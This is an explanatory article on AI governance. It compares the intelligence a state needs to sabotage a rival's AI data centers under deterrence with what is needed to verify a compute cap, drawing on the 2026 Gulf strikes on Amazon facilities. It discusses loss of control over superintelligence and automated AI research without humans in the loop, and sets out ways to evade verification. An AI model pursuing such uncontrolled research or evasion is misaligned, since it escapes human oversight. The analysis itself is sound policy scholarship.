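# What a State Must Know to Keep a Rival's AI Projects Vulnerable, and What It Must Know to Confirm Limits on AI Compute

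## What are the two kinds of information, and why does each matter?

Researchers and strategists have proposed two ways to keep states from racing each other to advanced AI, and both depend on information about a rival's data centers. The first is deterrence, in which each state stays able to disable the other's AI projects so that neither dares to bid for dominance. The second is an agreed cap on computing power, with checks that everyone keeps to it. A state needs the kind of information a saboteur would want for deterrence, and the kind an auditor would want for a cap. Much of this information comes from the same buildings, but a government would use it to answer different questions.

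### Chips, training and the units of compute

An AI chip is a processor that does very large numbers of simple calculations at once. Developers install these chips by the thousand in data centers, which supply electricity, cooling and fast links between machines. *Compute* means both the calculations and the capacity to do them.

Companies use the chips mainly for training and inference. Training creates a model by processing enormous amounts of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its output improves. Inference means running the finished model, such as to answer a customer's question. Most chips that do inference can also train, so the chips in a building can't show whether an operator is telling the truth when it says the building only serves customers. This is an important point in MIRI's *Summary*, in which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,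 an American nonprofit, condenses a 2024 technical report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart on verifying AI agreements.

Engineers measure the work in a training run in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does per second. Nvidia's H100 chip reaches about 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak. Because data centers hold a mixture of chips, analysts convert their capacity into H100-equivalents, so a chip with half the H100's peak rate counts as half of one. No real workload runs at the peak for long, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. The share of the peak rate that a workload achieves is its utilization, here 40%.

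The total for a run is then the number of chips, times the peak rate, times utilization, times the seconds it lasts. For 10,000 H100-equivalents working for 100 days:

10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP

A compute cap can limit different parts of this sum, and the choice changes what a verifier has to find out. (The limits that follow are round numbers for illustration.)

- **Operations per run.** Under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, the cluster above would have to stop after about 29 days. A cluster a tenth the size would hit the same limit after about 290 days. A verifier therefore has to know what the chips have been doing over time, and for which run.
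- **Speed of a cluster.** Suppose no cluster may exceed 10^18 FLOP/s at peak, or 1,000 H100-equivalents. The 100-day run now takes 1,000 days. This cap slows large runs without forbidding them, and a verifier has to know which chips work together.
- **Stock of chips.** A state may hold only so many H100-equivalents in total. A verifier can count without asking about use, which is the attraction. But the cap also catches chips that only serve customers, and it leaves the owner free to put the whole stock into a single run.

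All of these limit an ingredient of dangerous AI rather than the danger itself. MIRI calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms make the proxy less useful because developers get more capability from the same number of operations.

### Deterrence through sabotage

The deterrence proposal comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; Alexandr Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They named their regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction.

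Their argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state with sole control of such a system might develop new weapons so quickly that no rival could respond, and if it lost control of the system, it would endanger everyone, including itself. Rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whether they expect it to succeed or to go wrong.

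"Superintelligence Strategy" is most concerned about what it calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with no humans in the loop. It gives the hypothetical example of 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A lead of a few months could then become impossible to close, which is why a rival would want to act early.

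Hendrycks and colleagues also think that rivals have the means to act, from spying and covert tampering to cyberattacks and missiles. Above-ground data centers currently have no defense against hypersonic missiles. They estimate that burying the data centers would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars, and would still leave them exposed to hackers and disloyal insiders. They conclude that MAIM already describes the position of the AI powers, in which any power that seeks a monopoly must expect a rival to wreck its project before it nears completion.

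That conclusion holds only if projects stay "visible and vulnerable", as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) put it in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. A state must see a rival's project to know when to act and what to hit, and it must be able to reach the project to threaten it. To keep projects within reach, the 2025 proposal includes understandings not to fortify data centers. These are modeled on the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which Washington and Moscow limited their missile defenses so that each remained exposed to the other.

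Critics have especially questioned the visibility condition. Iskander Rehman of RAND, an American policy research organization, and his colleagues warned that a state with poor intelligence about a rival's progress might attack too soon. Jason Ross Arnold similarly warned that a sudden jump in capability can surprise states that observe each other badly. Hendrycks and Khoja accept both dangers but argue that the race for superintelligence creates them with or without MAIM. They may be right, but a government that relied on MAIM would still need enough current information to disable a rival's AI project, by cyber or physical means, if it decided to. Having that information can be called strike-readiness.

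### An agreed cap and the problem of trust

Supporters of a verified cap want states to put the limit in writing and then check it. In MIRI's outline, verifiers first check where the chips are and then how their owners use them. Inspectors could visit data centers and count the chips, much as American and Russian inspectors counted nuclear weapons under the START treaty. Chips could help confirm their own location by exchanging signals with several servers, since the delay gives a rough distance to each one. Operators could log the work their chips do, and verifiers could rerun a sample of it on machines that both sides trust.

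Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that a moratorium on AI development would be "toothless" without a way to verify compliance, and their reasoning applies to a cap as well. They argued that militaries want the capabilities a moratorium would rule out, such as hacking, and that each side would suspect the other of secret work and, with no way to check, continue its own. Separately, they argued that states will break treaties unless somebody threatens force.

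Better verification answers only one of these two objections. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) took up the checking problem a few months later in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They define verifiability as the extent to which states can determine whether others are complying. Even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions about both the technology and the politics, they judged that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of their schemes needs special-purpose monitoring hardware inside the data centers and a separate facility, verified by both sides, for running confidential checks. Their judgment is a forecast, since states would first have to develop and install this equipment. If it all worked, a state could detect its rival's cheating, but it would still have to decide how to respond.

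Hendrycks and colleagues, who favor deterrence, argue that the threat of sabotage gives a state leverage to demand inspections. They say a rival has reason to agree, because inspections lower the risk of an attack on a data center that only runs chatbots. Hendrycks and Khoja also describe deterrence as a stage that could develop into international verification. So the two proposals are more compatible than they seem, at least on paper, but it is unclear whether the same information can serve both.

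### A claim about one site and a claim about all of them

A defense minister who relied on deterrence would ask: "Could we stop this project if we had to?" That is a question about particular places. If the project depends on a data center that the minister's analysts have located and studied, they can answer it without knowing what else the rival owns. (If the developer can carry on somewhere else, they need to know about the somewhere else too, and the question gets harder.)

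An official in charge of a compute cap would ask whether all of the rival's compute is within the limit, including any that nobody has found.

A made-up example shows how much difference this makes. A rival has ten data centers with 10,000 H100-equivalents each, which puts it 5,000 over the agreed cap of 95,000. The watching state must rely on its own intelligence services, which have a 90% chance of finding each site, independently of the others. The project the watching state fears is at one of the ten sites.

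There is a 90% chance that it has found that one site, and about a 35% chance (0.9^10) that it has found all ten. In the remaining 65% of cases, its analysts count 90,000 H100-equivalents or fewer and wrongly report that the rival is within the cap.

The analysts' odds get worse if the rival spreads its compute across more sites. If the rival splits the same 100,000 H100-equivalents evenly among 100 sites, the analysts must find at least 96 sites before their count exceeds the cap. The chance of that is only about 2%, even on the generous assumption that small sites are as easy to find as big ones. MIRI also argues that monitoring focused on large data centers gives would-be cheaters a reason to distribute their training over many smaller ones.

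A careful analyst would add an allowance for sites that the search has probably missed, but the size of that allowance depends on how good the search is, and the rival is working to make it worse. Analysts who have found the project's data center can also watch it to confirm that they have the right place, whereas analysts who have found all ten sites cannot confirm from their list that there is no eleventh.

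A state can prove that a rival has broken the cap by finding chips that add up to more than the limit, even if the rest stay hidden. Confirming that the rival has kept to the cap is harder because the state must account for all of the rival's chips. A treaty needs that confirmation if its members are to go on complying.

### Where diplomacy stands

As of early December 2026, public statements show no sign that the United States and China have agreed on a compute cap. Their talks about AI cover other topics.

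In September the United States and China discussed AI during a round of trade consultations, their first AI dialogue under that mechanism, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Later that month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, and Beijing calls the talks the China-US AI Dialogue.

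Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda in a speech on November 10, covered by The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgment in command, and he mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It contains nothing about chips or limits on them.

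Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks includes this. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how it would work in practice. A compute cap could not take that form, because it needs a written number and someone to count the compute.

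The next session of the dialogue was scheduled for November 27, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. It is unclear whether the session took place.

American chip restrictions limit what China can buy or rent. On November 16 the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The restrictions are sometimes mistaken for a cap, but Washington imposes them alone, and they don't cap what China may own or build for itself or limit American compute.

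The prospects for a real cap on AI compute are poor. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and Trump has said he opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology. States can prepare to strike without a treaty. Hendrycks and Khoja assume that intelligence agencies spy on rival AI developers and that cyber commands prepare attacks on their data centers, because that is their job even when the stakes are low. If they are right, states are already gathering information for sabotage, while nobody has agreed on what a compute inspector would count.

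## What must a state know to be able to disable a rival's AI project?

To be able to disable a rival's AI project, a state must know where the project's computers are, which of the rival's data centers the project uses, how well those buildings would withstand an attack, and how far the work has progressed. It also needs a red line, meaning an activity by the rival that would trigger sabotage, and a way to detect when the rival crosses it. How much of this it needs depends on the attack it has in mind.

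### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues rank the possible attacks on an escalation ladder, an idea they take from nuclear strategy. If both sides know the rungs beforehand, neither should mistake a limited act of sabotage for the start of a war. The paper doesn't list what an attacker must know at each rung, but most of it follows from the kind of attack.

| Rung | What the attacker does | What the attacker must know |
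|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spies on the developer's staff, communications and facilities | Who works on the project and which systems they use |
| Covert sabotage | Steals the model's weights or secretly degrades a training run | How to reach people or systems inside the project, and which run matters |
| Overt cyberattack | Openly disrupts a data center or its power supply | Which computer systems the project depends on |
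| Physical attack | Damages a data center or its power supply | Where it is, how well protected it is, and whether the feared project runs there |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks many data centers, or threatens things unrelated to AI | What the rival's leaders would back down to protect |

As a state escalates from covert sabotage to physical attack, it needs different information, not just more. Covert sabotage requires access to people or systems, and a state with a well-placed insider could spoil a training run without learning which building it ran in. A physical attack requires knowing the project's location and can be done without an insider.

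The kind of intelligence a state has on its rival affects how violent a crisis becomes. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary, and they urge states to develop cyberattacks so that they don't have to resort to missiles. But a state with good satellites and no access to the rival's staff or networks has no real option short of a physical attack. It may then decide not to act at all. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of a nuclear war over a bombed data center.

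Covert sabotage is less likely to cause escalation, but the saboteur has trouble knowing whether it worked. Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs are hard to predict even without interference, which helps hide sabotage. The same unpredictability means that if the rival's new model disappoints, the saboteur can't be sure that sabotage was the cause. The saboteur also needs continued access to learn whether the developers have noticed and repaired the damage.

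### Finding the buildings

Today's largest data centers are hard to hide from above. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, notes that satellites can detect both the buildings and the power lines that feed them. It adds that probably no large data center currently runs on buried transmission lines.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, tests how much an analyst can learn from publicly available pictures. One case is a 100-megawatt data center under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder announced in late April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. But a picture from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and what looked like the steelwork neared completion only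 around August. FAS allows that the builder may have meant something else by "steel structures", but an analyst with free pictures could still tell that the project was months behind the builder's announcement.

The pictures also give a rough idea of a site's size. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, keeps a public database of large AI data centers. Its *Methodology* explains that analysts find sites through news, company announcements and satellite imagery, study the imagery alongside building permits, and estimate power, computing capacity and cost. Cooling is an especially useful clue because the equipment usually sits outdoors. The analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and infer how much power the site uses.

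FAS reports that this method gave about 200 to 500 megawatts for xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis, whose published capacity was 300 megawatts. Epoch AI warns that true cooling capacity may be double or half its estimate, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. An error that large would ruin an audit, but a military planner could tolerate it, since clusters of 100,000 and 200,000 chips are both worth worrying about. The method also works across borders. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* includes a November 2026 estimate that a Huawei site in China has 7% of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest site.

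Both organizations are better at watching a site than at finding one. FAS says that even a very large data center may look too much like other industrial buildings for an analyst to spot it without already knowing where to look. Epoch estimated in November 2025 that its database covered about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. (Smaller sites are harder still. At about 10 megawatts, as *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) points out, power use alone doesn't distinguish an AI data center from a cryptocurrency mine.)

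Intelligence agencies have better imagery than the public and can look for data centers without waiting for companies to announce them. In April 2026 Iran's armed forces published a video with a map that purported to show Stargate UAE, a huge AI data center under construction in Abu Dhabi. The location was not public, but two people familiar with the matter later confirmed it to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. A state should probably assume that a determined rival can locate a project of this size.

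### Finding out which building matters

Knowing a site's address is of limited use if the state doesn't know what the computers there do. FAS found that imagery cannot show the chips inside a finished building or their activity. Pictures taken before the roof goes on may show where the racks will stand, but pictures of a running site show little. Cars in the parking lot only show that staff are probably at work.

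*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that infrared cameras could show whether a data center is in use, because constant work and cooling may keep its temperature steady all day. It also says that satellites probably cannot tell AI data centers from other kinds. Even if they could, heat would not show whether the chips were training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

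A state also can't be sure who uses a data center from knowing who owns it, because AI companies rent much of their computing power from cloud companies, sometimes on secret terms. Epoch admits that after a perfect analysis of a data center it might still be "in the dark about who uses it". The state has to find out from an insider, from intercepted communications or from an inspection the rival allows. It may therefore need an insider to choose the target of a physical attack, even though it doesn't need one to carry out the attack.

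What a state must know can also change without any change to the building itself. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer could move its training to another facility after an attack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes growing success in spreading training over many smaller clusters, which would leave an attacker no single building to identify. Hendrycks and colleagues' case for deterrence is much stronger if the feared project needs one enormous cluster than if it can use several ordinary ones.

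### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

The 2026 war in the Gulf included strikes on data centers. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had confirmed that drones directly struck two of its facilities in the UAE and that a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, wrote that these were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any conflict.

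The physical damage lasted. AWS divides each region into "availability zones" of one or more data centers. In April, disruption to a second zone made the whole Bahrain region unavailable. In September, the company said it could not restore access to Bahrain or to one of its three zones in the UAE (Khaleej Times, *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain*, 2026). Some customers permanently lost data (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026).

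Much of the work continued despite the strikes. AWS had told its Bahrain customers to move after the first strike, and it says most did so before the April disruption. Many were already running their applications from other parts of the world when Amazon confirmed the renewed disruption, the company said in CRN's *AWS Data Center ‘Disrupted’ By Drones In Middle East*. Most affected customers in the UAE also resumed operations elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach, according to the AWS statement in Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers*. These claims all come from Amazon, which has an interest in reassuring its customers. Banking, payments and delivery apps did suffer outages.

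Iran seems to have known less about what the buildings were for than about where they were. The Iranian news agency Fars said the attack on the Bahrain facility was meant to identify the role of such centers in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The American military runs some of its computing on AWS, including some intelligence uses of Anthropic's AI model Claude. A week after the strikes, Kahn wrote that it was not known whether they had affected any military work.

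An AI project would be harder to restore after a missile strike than a bank's app, because a large training run needs thousands of AI chips working together, whereas the app needs a modest number of ordinary servers, which the bank can rent in another country.

Suppose an attack destroys the cluster on day 60 of the earlier example, a 100-day run on 10,000 H100-equivalents, but the developers have an up-to-date copy of the partly trained model elsewhere. If they have a second cluster of the same size, they need another 40 days to finish. On a cluster a quarter of the size, they need 160. If they have no other cluster, they must build or rent one, and FAS gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time to bring a data center from concept to operation. The same attack could therefore cause anything from no delay to a delay of more than two years. To predict the delay, the attacker must know about the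 rival's copies and spare chips, neither of which is at the site it attacked.

### Hardness and the case against burying

After the strikes, Emirati officials began to rethink the country's biggest AI project, a planned five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi whose first phase is Stargate UAE. Sources told Reuters that the rest of the campus will probably become a network of data centers across the country. The Straits Times adds that officials are considering air defenses, underground construction for some facilities, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data. G42, the Emirati company in charge, says work is progressing as planned. Reuters could not determine how close the new plan was to approval or how it would affect costs and schedules.

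These plans are relevant to Hendrycks and colleagues' argument that burying a superintelligence project would be too slow and too expensive to be practical. The researchers also argue that cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be much harder than cooling the smaller installations already there. If the project later needed ten times as many chips, the owner could hardly enlarge the cavern. A rival would also have years to sabotage the construction.

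Hendrycks and colleagues cite no particular project for their estimates of time and cost, but if the estimates are about right, building underground would cause a severe delay. Three to five times the usual 18 to 30 months is four and a half to twelve and a half years. Epoch AI says that the largest data centers now go from empty land to operation in under two years, so competitors on the surface could build a data center, train models in it and build another before the underground one was finished.

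Cost is a weaker obstacle. The first gigawatt of the Emirati campus costs $30 billion, so all five gigawatts would cost about $150 billion above ground at the same rate. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that building underground would add several hundred billion dollars, which would more than double the total. But a government that expected either to dominate the world or to be dominated might pay it.

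A bigger gap in the argument is that states can protect a project in ways other than burying one giant supercomputer. The UAE is reportedly considering burying some facilities, spreading out others and protecting the rest with air defenses. These measures wouldn't make a site invulnerable, especially to hypersonic missiles, but they may work well enough against the Iranian drones and missiles that worry Emirati planners. A site's vulnerability depends on who is attacking, so each state has to judge whether its own weapons could disable a rival's facilities.

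Burying a data center can also hide it, which is a bigger problem for an attacker than the physical protection. A state can still threaten a buried data center it knows about by hacking it, recruiting its staff or attacking something else the rival values, but it can do very little about one it hasn't found. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) discusses sites in mines or excavated cavities, with their own power supply and with construction disguised as mining or civil works. It considers them much easier to maintain than data centers under the sea, though even there it judges a training run on 100,000 H100-equivalents technically feasible under demanding conditions. However, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that intelligence agencies already have several ways to detect underground construction.

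Hendrycks and colleagues propose understandings between states not to fortify AI projects, partly because even rumors of fortification could make a rival fear a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a state that hardened its projects and dismissed demands for transparency and negotiation would give rivals ample confirmation that its intentions were belligerent.

The Gulf war makes that inference less safe. The UAE has an ordinary reason to protect its data centers, and Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat, told Reuters that such changes are "vitally necessary". American companies are helping to build the campus, but interceptors bought to stop Iranian drones would also make it harder for anyone else to attack. States that agreed not to fortify would therefore have to specify which protections count. They might allow air defenses against drones but forbid deep burial. Satellites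 would help somewhat in checking compliance, since they show construction better than other activity.

### When to act

A state also has to decide when to act, and a project is easiest to observe from outside during construction, when it poses the least threat. FAS describes how analysts can follow a data center from site clearing through foundations, steel and roofing to the installation of power and cooling. At that stage the project has no model, and nobody outside can be sure what the building will be used for. Images of the site hardly change once training begins.

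*Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by MIRI's governance team, argues that an attack during training would probably achieve little, because developers track a model's performance closely and can return to a version they saved before the sabotage. According to the essay, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have. AI chips are spread over many sites under different operators, so an attack on them would probably miss many too. In the wargames the essay's author had seen, the United States and China routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept advancing, but more slowly. The author admits that this is a limited sample.

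Once a model is trained, destroying the data center that produced it does not destroy the model, because the model is a set of files and its owner can keep copies anywhere. The owner would still need a great many chips to run thousands of copies of the model as researchers. An attacker could target those chips instead, but it would have to find every cluster big enough for this.

MIRI concludes that sabotage delays a project rather than stopping it, and that a delay may not deter a state that thinks it is competing for world dominance. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can be useful even against such a state, because the rival would have to spend heavily on protection and the threat might push it toward less risky research methods. They also claim that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. If so, an attack on a data center would do much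 more lasting harm when the rival couldn't replace its chips. The rival's stock of spare chips and its access to new ones would then be among the most important things for an attacker to know.

### Seeing the red line

Hendrycks and colleagues' main candidate for a red line is an intelligence recursion (fully automated AI research). Hendrycks has written that a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. MIRI doubts that they could detect it in time.

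MIRI bases its case on a checklist of conditions for deterrence, three of which concern the red line. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, and the state making the threat must be able to detect a crossing and tell the rival clearly where the line is. A recursion is hard to detect because it closely resembles acceptable work. A company whose AI systems write most of its software may have the same buildings and chips as one whose AI systems have taken over the research.

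The rival may also cross over gradually. AI systems take on a little more of the research with each new model, and no single step looks serious enough to justify an attack. Strategists call this salami slicing. MIRI adds that developers have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do, and that they can make a model considerably more capable after its main training. A foreign government has to judge this from a distance, partly by interpreting what it overhears the developers say.

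Inspections would make the judgment easier, but MIRI calls it circular to rely on the threat of sabotage to obtain them. To make the threat, a state needs a red line that it can monitor, and to monitor the line, it needs the inspections. MIRI's proposed solution is for the state to threaten something else, such as harmless AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival allows inspections. But states have reason to resist that sort of blackmail, and nobody could take information obtained under such pressure at face value.

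Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't need a precise red line. American generals have indicated that they might respond to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the threat by taking down the American power grid. Laws also constrain people despite using imprecise words like "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a line can be too vague, and give "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans across most tasks) as an example. But they think states can start with a line that has some ambiguity and clarify it by talking. If talking fails, a state can use minor sabotage early on to signal that its rival has gone too far.

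This is a reasonable answer to the demand for clarity, but it doesn't deal with monitoring. A state knows when a cyberattack has taken down its power grid, but it may not notice when a rival begins a recursion. Uncertainty about where the line lies can make a rival more careful, but a rival that thinks nobody can see what it is doing has much less reason to care about it.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer the charge of circularity better. They say that deterrence can begin with what states can do alone, and that security at most AI labs is "remarkably lax". If spies can already see enough to recognize a recursion, a state can make its first threat without inspections and then use the threat to obtain them. This avoids the circularity, at least as long as security stays poor. A rival could bring the problem back by vetting its staff and protecting its networks, which is much cheaper than moving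 a supercomputer underground and looks much less like preparation for war.

MIRI would rather draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in large data centers. A foreign government is more likely to detect those, and it would have more time to respond. But states would have to forgo or delay some of the benefits of advanced AI, since the line would also apply to projects that would never have threatened anyone. The threatening state would need to know less about what a rival's researchers were doing on a given day, but it would have to measure how much compute the rival had gathered, which is close to the job of an inspector under a compute cap.

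## What must be known to confirm that a compute cap is kept?

To confirm that a rival is keeping a compute cap, a verifier must know how many AI chips the rival has, how much work they could have done and what work they did. The verifier also needs good reason to believe that the rival isn't hiding enough other chips to break the cap. How hard this is depends on where states set the cap, and existing proposals differ by up to a factor of a thousand.

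### The threshold and the counting rules

The strictest cap is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor runs above 10^22. By their own count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. (An earlier proposal, *Taking control* (2023), had the same 10^24 as the first threshold for a moratorium.)

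*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10^25 FLOP as a ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite. Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten's survey of eight proposals, *How to Catch a GPU*, lists 10^25 as that paper's own cap, and Koopmanschap worked on both. The survey lists a cap of 10^27 for *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Anthony Aguirre, 2025). The other four proposals, including Harack and colleagues', focus on methods of checking and don't specify a cap.

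The last two columns of the table give calculated values for how long a data center with 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization would need to reach each cap, and for the smallest secret cluster that could reach it in a year.

| Proposal | Ban on runs above | Oversight begins at | Time for the data center to reach the ban | Secret cluster that could reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP, or a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents | 7 hours | 80 H100-equivalents |
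| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | 3 days | 800 H100-equivalents |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 290 days | 80,000 H100-equivalents |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 290 days | 80,000 H100-equivalents |

A verifier of the 10^24 cap would have to look for clusters small enough to fit inside a shipping container. With a cap of 10^27, the verifier could ignore almost everything smaller than a very large data center, unless the rival had linked several smaller ones together. The inspections would differ so much that nobody can design them or estimate their cost until states have chosen the cap.

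Miotti and colleagues would also limit a cluster's speed to 10^19 FLOP/s, and Aguirre would limit it to 10^20 FLOP/s. If Miotti's limit refers to peak speed, a legal cluster would need almost eight years to do 10^27 FLOP. An inspector would then care much more about the speed limit than about the limit on operations. The data center in the table has a peak speed of 10^20 FLOP/s, which is ten times Miotti's limit and equal to Aguirre's.

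States must also agree on what counts as one operation. Chips can calculate with more or less precise numbers, and an H100 does about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. If every 8-bit operation counts as one, the data center's capacity is about twice its 16-bit rate. Scher and colleagues would use either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so that a developer can't make a run look smaller by changing the precision.

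Confirming a cap also requires knowing where a training run begins and ends. Developers often train a model, stop, and then train it further, which engineers call post-training. The draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, and this limit also applies to models that existed before the treaty. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a different method, taken from a hardware design by James Petrie and colleagues. In this method, chips add up all the operations used to take a model from its random starting point to its final weights.

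Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP, then trains it further in three rounds of 9 × 10^22 FLOP each. Every round is within the limits of the draft treaty, but the total is 1.17 × 10^24 FLOP. Even with perfect records, an inspector couldn't tell whether the model was legal until states had agreed whether to count the rounds separately or add them up. In reinforcement learning, a model produces huge numbers of practice answers, and states would also have to decide whether the operations that produce them count as training.

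### Four ways to cheat

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker of RAND and his colleagues divide verification into two jobs. The verifier must check the uses of compute that the rival has declared and rule out undeclared uses. A declaration can be false, or it can accurately describe a use that the agreement forbids. Undeclared work can run on chips the verifier knows about or on chips it doesn't know about.

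A violation of a compute cap is by far the easiest to detect when the rival truthfully declares the illegal run, because the verifier only has to add up the operations. The other three cases need separate methods, and a sensible cheater will choose the one the verifier is worst at detecting. Baker and colleagues therefore estimate that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance that the weakest check would catch it. They also warn that a rival could combine smaller violations, such as by doing half of a banned run on declared chips and half on hidden ones. To guard against this, verifiers could set the threshold for each check at half the overall limit.

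Baker and colleagues consider "large-scale" uses of compute, meaning thousands of chips working for several months. But 2,000 H100-equivalents can do about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in two months, four times the cap in the draft treaty. Methods that work well at that scale might therefore miss the smallest runs that Scher and colleagues want to ban.

### Counting the chips

A verifier needs a list of the chips before it can check what they have been used for. Under the draft treaty, governments would have 120 days to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents in their territory, move it into a declared facility if necessary, and submit a register. It would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they connect to each other. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and announce any transfer of chips at least 14 days ahead.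 A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had overseen its destruction, so that an owner couldn't pass off working chips as scrap.

Scher and colleagues chose a limit of 16 H100s as a compromise. At 8-bit precision and 50% utilization, 16 H100s need about a week to do 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring begins, but two years to do 10^24 FLOP, where the ban begins. They cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals own that many. A lower limit would be stricter, but it would make the clusters even harder for authorities to find. Owners of small clusters could keep their chips but might have to install them in a larger data center and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

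Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that verifiers should rely mainly on tracking chips rather than finding secret buildings. A rival can make several buildings work as one, and a hidden building may be hard to detect, but nearly all advanced chips come from a handful of companies. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start immediately by counting chips in person and using cameras to check that they stay in place. Remote checks, in which chips report their own location, would need more secure chips. Each chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, and an owner who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

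The narrow supply chain also makes it practical to track new chips from the factory. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory used with them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that produce the processors. Inspectors would start at the plants that make the memory and the processors and follow the chips through testing, packaging, assembly and installation in a declared data center. If inspectors couldn't monitor a factory, it would have to stop making AI chips.

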